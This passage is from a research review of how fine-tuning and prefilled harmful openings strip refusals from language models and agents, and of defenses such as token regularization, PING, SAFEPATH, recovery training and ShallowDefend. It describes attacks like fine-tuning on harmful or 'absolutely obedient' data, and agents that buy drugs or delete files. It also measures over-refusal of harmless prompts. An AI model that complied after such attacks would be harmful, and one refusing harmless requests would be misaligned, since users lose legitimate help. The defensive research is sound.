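Keeping a token's logit constant doesn't keep its probability constant, because the probability also depends on all the other logits. In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 2.89 for "I" and 0 for both "Sure" and "1.", the probability of "I" is 0.90. If training raises the logit of "1." to 3.58 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "I" drops to 0.33, but the penalty is still zero.

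The method still worked well. Bach and Tran fine-tuned two models on Alpaca using LoRA at two ranks (sizes of the added weights). Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful responses before training. After ordinary LoRA training, 23.7% of its responses were harmful at rank 16 and 31.7% at rank 32. Protecting "I" in the loss reduced these rates to 2.9% and 0.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rates fell from 13.8% and 14.5% to 3.1% and 1.5%, close to the 1.4% measured before training. These results are better evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data than any in the PACT paper.

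The method also kept the rates low when the models were trained on 100 purely harmful examples. Llama 2's rate was 0.0%, compared with 62.3% after ordinary training. Llama 3's was 4.0% when the loss protected both "I" and "cannot", compared with 47.3% after ordinary training.

It is less clear that the choice of words matters. Bach and Tran found that protecting randomly chosen tokens also made the fine-tuned Llama 2 safer, and they say the reason is uncertain. The penalty applies at every position of every training answer, so it may limit changes to the model in general. That would fit the finding that a warmup or a gentler training schedule prevents much of the damage from harmless data.

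The penalty did not noticeably interfere with learning. In one comparison, the loss on held-out data was 0.79 with ordinary training and 0.81 with a strong penalty. The method also beat ordinary LoRA by 16 or 17 points on commonsense questions at ranks 32 and 64, but mainly because ordinary LoRA became unstable at those ranks. At rank 16 the two were within a point of each other.

Each update took 581 milliseconds instead of 435. A more practical difficulty is that Bach and Tran set *λ* higher for risky datasets than for harmless ones, which a fine-tuning service can't easily do if it doesn't know what its customers have uploaded. Neither Bach and Tran nor Wang and colleagues report how often their models refuse harmless requests.

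### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

Protecting the start of a refusal is useful only if the model continues to refuse. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful programming examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would begin with a refusal. Where that probability was between 0.9 and 1, the model began with a refusal and then became harmful in 22 of 32 responses. Where it was between 0.6 and 0.9, the same happened in 52 of 68.

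These models were fine-tuned on harmful answers, which also damages later positions, so the problem is probably milder after harmless fine-tuning. But it explains why protecting only the first tokens can fail against deliberately harmful data.

Tian and colleagues' own method, SAFEHOLD, adds eight harmful requests with complete refusals to training. One term of its loss keeps the model's entire next-token distribution at the first position close to the aligned model's, and another trains the model on the whole refusal. SAFEHOLD reduced models' compliance with harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The models refused only 2.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Using both terms worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. The gain over the first term alone is more relevant here because it comes from training on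 the rest of the refusal.

### What happens to agents

An agent is a system in which a language model acts on a computer, for example by clicking on web pages or running code. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of agent tasks. They tested all five as coding agents, with harmful tasks such as deleting critical system files. They also tested three of them as web agents on mock websites, with harmful tasks such as buying drugs or posting abuse. The table shows the percentages before and after fine-tuning.

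| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0 → 6.8 | 32.9 → 64.4 | 2.4 → 22.4 |
| Web, GLM-4-9B | 4.1 → 4.1 | 20.5 → 54.8 | 5.5 → 17.0 |
| Web, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7 → 11.0 | 49.3 → 60.3 | 3.0 → 7.3 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2 → 2.6 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Code, GLM-4-9B | 13.7 → 1.5 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 22.6 → 72.6 |
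| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 → 3.1 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 70.2 → 85.5 |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 40.1 → 37.0 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 41.1 → 70.2 |
| Code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.9 → 3.2 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 50.8 → 83.9 |

Every agent carried out more harmful tasks, but not always because it refused less. The GLM web agent refused 4.1% both before and after, but it had become better at using websites for both good and bad purposes. The two Llama agents and the Gemini agent are the clearest cases of lost refusals.

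Hahm and colleagues report the probabilities of the Llama web agent's first three tokens when the task was to buy cocaine. Before fine-tuning, the model gave "I" a probability of 76.7%, then "can" 93.2% and "'t" 98.8%, so it would begin with "I can't" about 71% of the time. After fine-tuning, the most probable first token was "#", at 99.2%, followed by "Element" and a colon at practically 100% each. The number sign starts a comment in the agent's code. Here the comment described the link to the shop's illicit substances, and the agent then clicked that link.

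"I" was no longer among the four most probable first tokens, because the training examples had taught the agent to start with a comment or a command where it used to start a refusal. An agent can still refuse within this format by issuing an exit command with a message, but it has to learn to do so.

### "I can't" and the search for a better opening

Hahm and colleagues then put "I can't" at the start of every response from the fine-tuned Llama agents. The web agent refused all the harmful tasks, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. For the coding agent, that share fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. The 84.3% is higher than the coding agent's figure in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

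The coding agent still carried out 48.1% of the harmful tasks when its answer began with "I can't", down from 63.4%, and it refused only 11.1%. As in the experiment by Tian and colleagues, starting an answer with the first words of a refusal did not ensure that the model would refuse.

Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that works better. It goes through these steps:

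1. A capable model such as GPT-4o proposes several openings.
2. The agent tries each one on a few harmful and harmless tasks.
3. Each opening gets a score, which is the share of harmful tasks refused plus the share of harmless tasks not refused. The maximum is 2.
4. GPT-4o sees the best openings so far, with their scores, and proposes new ones. If no opening has reached a minimum score yet, it starts afresh.
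5. After the last round, the opening with the highest score goes in front of every response.

In the first version of the paper, Hahm and colleagues (2025) report that the search used only seven harmful and seven harmless tasks for the web agents and found nearly optimal openings within three or four rounds. The selected openings are mostly promises to help with good requests and refuse bad ones. The one for the Llama web agent also starts with "#", so it fits the format that the agent has learned.

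Such an opening, like SAFEPATH's phrase, leaves the model to decide whether to refuse, so the model must still be able to recognise harmful requests. There is good evidence that this ability survives fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues could use a model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well after harmful fine-tuning as before.

PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66.2 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points in both. The results for the coding agents vary a lot:

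| Coding agent | Harmful tasks refused, without PING → with PING | Harmless tasks completed, without PING → with PING |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 35.6% | 71.8% → 68.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.5% → 63.5% | 72.6% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% → 29.9% | 85.5% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% → 73.0% | 70.2% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% → 69.5% | 83.9% → 79.0% |

Of the 124 harmless tasks, the agents completed between six fewer and two more with the protection than without it, so it barely reduced their usefulness. But even with the protection, the Llama and Qwen coding agents refused only about a third of the harmful tasks.

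The last two rows test text added to the end of the user's prompt, so they are not evidence about openings. Hahm and colleagues put the text there because the makers of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini don't let users set the start of a response. The Llama web agent refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks with the text in the prompt, compared with 79.4% with an opening in the response. The two closed models may be better than Llama at following a written instruction.

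### The SAFEPATH phrase without training

Jeung and colleagues also tested SAFEPATH without any training. For every request, the software writes "Let's think about safety first" at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. The results can be compared directly with those from fine-tuning on the same phrase. The 7B and 8B models are the distilled DeepSeek models from the earlier experiments.

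| Model | Version | StrongReject, harmful | BeaverTails, harmful | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 49.2% | 41.4% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| 7B | Phrase inserted | 14.8% | 22.1% | 94.6% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 7B | Trained on phrase | 10.4% | 12.7% | 94.4% | 51.0% | 46.7% |
| 8B | Original | 37.3% | 36.2% | 90.4% | 44.4% | 53.3% |
| 8B | Phrase inserted | 9.8% | 20.7% | 80.6% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
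| 8B | Trained on phrase | 0.0% | 7.7% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Inserting the phrase achieved more than half of training's improvement on BeaverTails for both models and a larger share on StrongReject, but training did better on both tests. Inserting the phrase also made the 8B model solve 49 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems, while training made it solve 32 fewer.

The untrained version also helped the larger distilled models. On the 32B model, the rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails fell from 32.0% to 16.2%, and the average reasoning score hardly changed. Closing the reasoning block immediately, so that the model answers without thinking, made all five distilled models even safer. On the 32B model, it reduced the harmful response rate to 6.0%, but the average reasoning score fell from 74.9% to 55.2%.

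Yang, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison and also measured refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | StrongReject, harmful: original / inserted / trained | XSTest, harmless refused: original / inserted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 49.2% / 24.6% / 6.4% | 13.2% / 38.0% / 54.8% |
| 8B | 37.3% / 10.5% / 2.6% | 5.2% / 22.4% / 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% / 0.3% / 1.9% | 1.6% / 6.0% / 9.2% |

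On the 8B model, inserting the phrase before every response caused far fewer wrongful refusals than SAFEPATH's training did. If the training had only taught the model when to write the phrase, the rate of wrongful refusals would lie between 5.2%, the rate without the phrase, and 22.4%, the rate when it is always inserted. The rate was 74.8%, so training on the phrase's eight tokens must also have made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts after the phrase, or without it.

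A shorter opening can work just as well. Yang, Yu and colleagues tried safety-related openings of one to eight tokens, the shortest being a single word such as "Safety". One token reduced the 8B model's harmful response rate on StrongReject to 4.5%, compared with 10.5% for the full phrase. On the 7B model, the rates were 20.1% and 24.6%. Intermediate lengths made no consistent difference.

They also developed SafeToken, a compromise between training and inserting text. It adds one artificial token at the start of the response and trains only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model (4,096 numbers for the 8B model), leaving the model's own weights unchanged. On the 8B model, harmful responses on StrongReject fell to 2.2%, and the model refused 11.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, about half as many as with the inserted phrase. SafeToken was less successful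 on the 7B model, which refused 37.2% of the harmless prompts. A token trained for the beginning of the user's prompt gave no protection, which again suggests that the start of the response is the place that matters.

### Who has to be in control

Customers of a fine-tuning service usually control only the training data, while the provider controls the training code and decoding. Customers can therefore use only the methods that change the data, such as LookAhead Tuning or adding safe examples.

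| Method | Needs control of | Also needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added safe examples | Training data | Safe answers | 10% more examples in the test above |
| PACT | Training code | Base and aligned models, harmful requests | 1.6 times the training time, 1.8 times the memory |
| Safety token regularization | Training code | Aligned model, a few refusal words | 1.3 times the training time |
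| SAFEHOLD | Training code | Aligned model, eight harmful requests with refusals | Extra computation in each update |
| PING | Decoding | A model to propose openings, some test tasks | One search per agent, then a sentence per response |
| Untrained SAFEPATH | Decoding | Nothing | Eight tokens per response |

A customer who uploads harmful examples can't switch off a protective loss, which is a clear advantage for a provider that accepts data from strangers. The protection also becomes part of the model's weights, so it still works when someone else runs the model.

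An opening inserted at run time is easy to add to a model that is already in use and just as easy to remove. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without it. Even on a hosted service, the opening has to come first in the response, so a provider that lets users write those first words would lose the protection.

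## Training refusals that come after an unsafe beginning

A method that keeps the first words of an aligned model's responses unchanged can at best restore the model's original safety. Even with perfect protection, Llama-2-7B-Chat would still fulfill 42.1% of harmful requests when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Previews recovered well under half of the safety lost to fine-tuning, as measured by the prefilling test.

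The main objection to protecting the opening is that it preserves shallow alignment. The safety of the whole response still depends on the first few tokens, and the model has never learned to stop if one of them goes wrong. The obvious remedy is to train it on responses that start unsafely and then turn into refusals.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues (2024) built such examples from a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They trained the model to follow the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer with the complete refusal. In the paper's illustration, bomb-making instructions break off during the first step and are followed by "I cannot fulfill your request."

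The loss has one term for these examples and one for ordinary answers:

$$L = \alpha\, \operatorname{mean}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\, \operatorname{mean}_{(x',y')}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to abandon a harmful answer without learning to write one. The number of harmful tokens, *k*, is 0 in half of the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half.

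The researchers collected 256 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy whose safety training they had undone wrote the harmful answers. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, the second term used harmless requests from Alpaca (*x'*), with the original model's own answers (*y'*) as training targets. With *α* set to 0.2, each update used 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones.

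The table shows the harmful-response rate in the prefilling test. The last three rows differ in the largest value of *k* during training.

| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Trained with *k* up to 5 | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| Trained with *k* up to 25 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
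| Trained with *k* up to 100 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The training generalizes to beginnings somewhat longer than those the model saw, but not to much longer ones. After training on beginnings of at most five harmful tokens, the model recovered well from beginnings of ten tokens but badly from beginnings of forty.

The training reduced helpfulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 25.5% to 25.2%. None of the six benchmarks that Qi and colleagues used measures refusals of harmless requests, a side effect that SAFEPATH's first tests also missed.

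More of the usual safety training would not have had the same effect. In their 2026 paper on autoregressive consistency, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data, one with plain refusals and the other with refusals that came after 50 harmful tokens. When tested on responses that began with 25 harmful tokens, the model trained on plain refusals failed to refuse 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other model.

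### How well the protection survives further fine-tuning

Someone can still remove many of the recovery-trained model's refusals by fine-tuning it with the ordinary loss. When Qi and colleagues did this with 100 harmful examples, the model's harmful-response rate rose to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same training. Training the model to regard itself as absolutely obedient raised the rate to 53.9%, compared with 79.5% for the original.

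Training on harmless data did far less damage to the model that had gone through recovery training. The rate was 2.1% instead of 23.4% after SAMSum, 3.8% instead of 15.4% after SQL, and 0.9% instead of 3.3% after GSM8K. Qi and colleagues describe the model as only slightly more durable, which understates the SAMSum result, where recovery training prevented nearly all of the damage with no change to the later training data or loss.

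A response to a direct request is harmful only if it starts badly and then continues badly:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{bad start}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{bad start})$$

As a made-up example, suppose fine-tuning raises the chance that a response starts unsafely to 30%. If the model always continues after an unsafe start, 30% of its responses are harmful, but if it continues only one time in ten, 3% are.

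This would explain the result only if the ability to recover survives fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues report no prefilling test after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have caused a hidden loss in the recovery-trained model, like the one that arithmetic training caused in the LookAhead Tuning experiments.

### Autoregressive consistency

Two groups have tried to explain why ordinary safety training alone doesn't teach a model to recover from an unsafe beginning. Lyu and colleagues start from a language model's tendency to continue as it began, which they call autoregressive consistency.

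A base model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal because it already gives them a probability near 1. Their theorem shows that this holds throughout training, not just at the first update. If one update hardly changes the model's predictions at the later positions, those probabilities stay near 1, so the next update hardly changes them either. The result holds for both the cross-entropy loss and DPO, provided that the updates are small enough in total. However, it assumes probabilities closer to 1 than those of real base models.

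The same tendency can apply in the middle of a response. A model that has begun to refuse may slip into harmful text later, and then it will tend to continue that too. Recovery examples of the kind above cover only harmful text at the start. Lyu and colleagues therefore train on harmful text at other positions, in a method they call adversarial safety alignment:

1. Take a refusal, cut it off at 32 random points, and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer after each cut.
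2. Score each of the resulting texts by how much the model prefers continuing the harmful answer to starting a refusal.
3. Pick the text with the highest score and train the model to write the complete refusal after it.

If *s* is one of these texts, *h'* the next part of the harmful answer, and *c* one of four stock openings such as "I cannot fulfill", the score is

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{|h'|}\log P_\theta(h' \mid s) - \max_{c}\, \frac{1}{|c|}\log P_\theta(c \mid s)$$

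Dividing by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths comparable. Because the score uses the current model, the hardest example changes as the model improves. Harmless answers from Alpaca again make up the rest of the data.

The table gives the failure rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 and 100 harmful tokens supplied.

| Training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Within a refusal, 25 | Within a refusal, 100 |
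|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial safety alignment | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful starts partly carried over to later positions, and training on later positions carried over almost completely to the start. Transfer from later positions to the start was weaker on Gemma-2-9B. With 25 tokens at the start, adversarial safety alignment failed 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for ordinary recovery training.

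The scoring is crude because a response counts as safe if a stock refusal phrase appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens, whatever else the response contains. A model that writes "I cannot" and then returns to the harmful answer would count as safe, and Tian and colleagues found that fine-tuned models do turn from refusals to harmful text. All three kinds of training also teach the model to write such phrases, so the test may overstate how well all three work. The comparison is also a little unfair to Qi and colleagues, because the recovery training always used 50 harmful tokens rather than a varying number. Lyu and colleagues report no effects on helpfulness.

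### Incomplete safety learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also blame weak gradients at later positions, but explain them differently in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive training signals from many terms of the loss, while late tokens receive signals from few. They also argue that the signal weakens as the preceding text gets longer. They give a formula for measuring the gradient at each position but no measurements, so this explanation is less well supported than the one based on token probabilities.

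To find where learning stopped too early, researchers look for base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In Llama 3, they counted about 45 of these tokens at the first positions of responses to harmful requests and 35 at later positions, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. Most were punctuation, line breaks and common words.

Tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does are poor evidence of unfinished learning. Each model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, so if the two models differ at all, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Even a perfectly trained model would leave some tokens that are more likely under the base model. There are also fewer of these tokens at later positions, where learning should be least complete if unfinished learning were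 the cause.

An experiment at run time provides more convincing evidence. At every step, Bach and colleagues lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to how strongly the base model favoured it. With four harmful tokens supplied, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful-response rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Alignment must therefore still push the model towards refusing after a harmful start, though too weakly to produce a refusal, because otherwise there would have been no effect to amplify.

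Because this requires running two models at once, they also developed a training method. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose logits exaggerate the difference between the aligned and base models:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}$$

A second term penalises the squared logits of the 100 tokens that the base model most strongly favours in harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests. This is an odd choice because the penalty pushes logits towards zero, which raises any that are negative.

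The next table gives two measures of harmful responses on AdvBench, one with a harmful opening supplied and one after harmless fine-tuning on Dolly. The paper calls the second a rejection rate, but lower is better, so it is presumably the share of harmful requests the model failed to reject.

| Model | Harmful opening supplied, before → after the method | After Dolly, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
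| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

MMLU scores stayed within a point of their original values. The newer models did much worse than Llama 2 when the response had a harmful opening, so shallow alignment is a fault of later chat models too.

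For Llama 2, Bach and colleagues also tested the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. With a harmful opening supplied, the rate was 0.8%, and after fine-tuning on Dolly it was 4.4%, the same as with their own method. Their more elaborate training therefore had no clear advantage over training on 256 requests and their refusals. The result also confirms, on different data, that recovery training makes refusals more durable under harmless fine-tuning. There is no such comparison for the three newer models.

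The method can also repair a model that has already lost refusals. Applying it to Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on Dolly reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 1.0%. In a separate comparison, where the model was given the opening of a harmful answer, repair lowered the rate from 78.4% to 44.5%, slightly below the 47.4% measured before fine-tuning. A repaired model can therefore refuse direct requests even though its refusals still depend on how its answer begins.

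### ShallowDefend and the case for staying early

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. They argue that if a few early tokens steer the whole response, a developer should use those tokens for something better than a stock refusal. Their model starts every reply with a line about the user's intent and the possible harm, then writes a line with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, before it answers.

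The researchers designed this method for conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. Reinforcement learning rewards the model if its decision in the last turn is correct and an answer follows. The researchers know in advance which conversations are harmful, so no judge has to read the answer. Half of the training conversations are harmless, so refusing everything would be wrong half the time. In a second version, a classifier scores the answer itself, and the model may also choose SAFE-REDIRECT, which steers the user towards something acceptable.

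The safe rate in the table is an average over five sets of multi-turn conversations. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. MT-Bench rates conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Version | Safe rate | XSTest, refused | XSB, refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| | Instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
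| | Reward for the decision | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| | Reward for the answer | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| | Instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% | 7.33 |
| | Reward for the decision | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| | Reward for the answer | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

The best competing methods reached 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. The MT-Bench scores support that, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts doubled on Llama, and when training included the reward for the decision, both models refused more than half of the XSB prompts. Like SAFEPATH's phrase, the assessment makes the model more likely to refuse prompts that contain alarming words, even though harmless conversations made up half of the training data.

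The decision line matters more than the assessment. Without the decision line, the trained model became less safe on every test. Without the assessment, its safety fell much less, but it refused more harmless requests. Forcing an untrained model to write REFUSE made all its answers safe, much as "I cannot" had made most of a base model's answers safe.

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when harmful text follows a decision to refuse. As the text got longer, Llama's protection weakened gradually, and the trained Qwen model soon did hardly better than the untrained one. The researchers accept this limit because their method is meant for services where users control only their own messages. That is reasonable for such services, but it leaves models with public weights unprotected.

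They did not fine-tune the finished models on new tasks. Ordinary training answers contain no decision line, so fine-tuning on a company's data could make the model skip it, much as Hahm and colleagues' web agent stopped saying "I can't".

### Combining recovery with protection of the opening

Protecting the opening makes an unsafe start less likely, and recovery training makes the model less likely to continue after one. Qi and colleagues combined the two by fine-tuning the recovery-trained Llama 2 with their constrained loss. All the runs in the table used a warmup.

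| Later fine-tuning data | Recovery training, ordinary loss | No recovery training, constrained loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 51.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 37.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |

Qi and colleagues saw no consistent gain from combining recovery training with the constraint. On harmless data, recovery training and a warmup were enough. Adding the constraint changed the result by two responses out of 330, in one direction or the other, and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 36.9%. On harmful data, the constraint accounted for most of the effect.

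These rates, too, are for direct requests. The combination could help more in a prefilling test after fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues don't report one.

Two later methods come close to combining protection of an answer's first words with training on recovery from an unsafe beginning. SAFEHOLD, by Tian and colleagues, protects the first token and trains on whole refusals, but these always follow a correct beginning, so the model learns to keep refusing but not to return to a refusal after a mistake. After harmful fine-tuning, the protected models still complied with 23.1% of harmful requests on average, which recovery examples might reduce. PACT, by Wang and colleagues, adjusts its target when a training answer begins harmfully, but it has no recovery examples either.

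Nobody appears to have combined recovery examples with LookAhead Tuning. The simplest way would be for the provider to train the model to recover before release and for the customer to add previews to the task data. To test this, one could fine-tune the recovery-trained Llama 2 on SAMSum with and without previews, then start its answers with 3, 10 and 40 harmful tokens.

A customer would find it harder to add recovery examples to the task data. The response in each example has to include the harmful beginning, and most fine-tuning software computes the loss on the entire response. Unless the customer can exclude the harmful tokens from the loss, each example also trains the model to begin a harmful answer.
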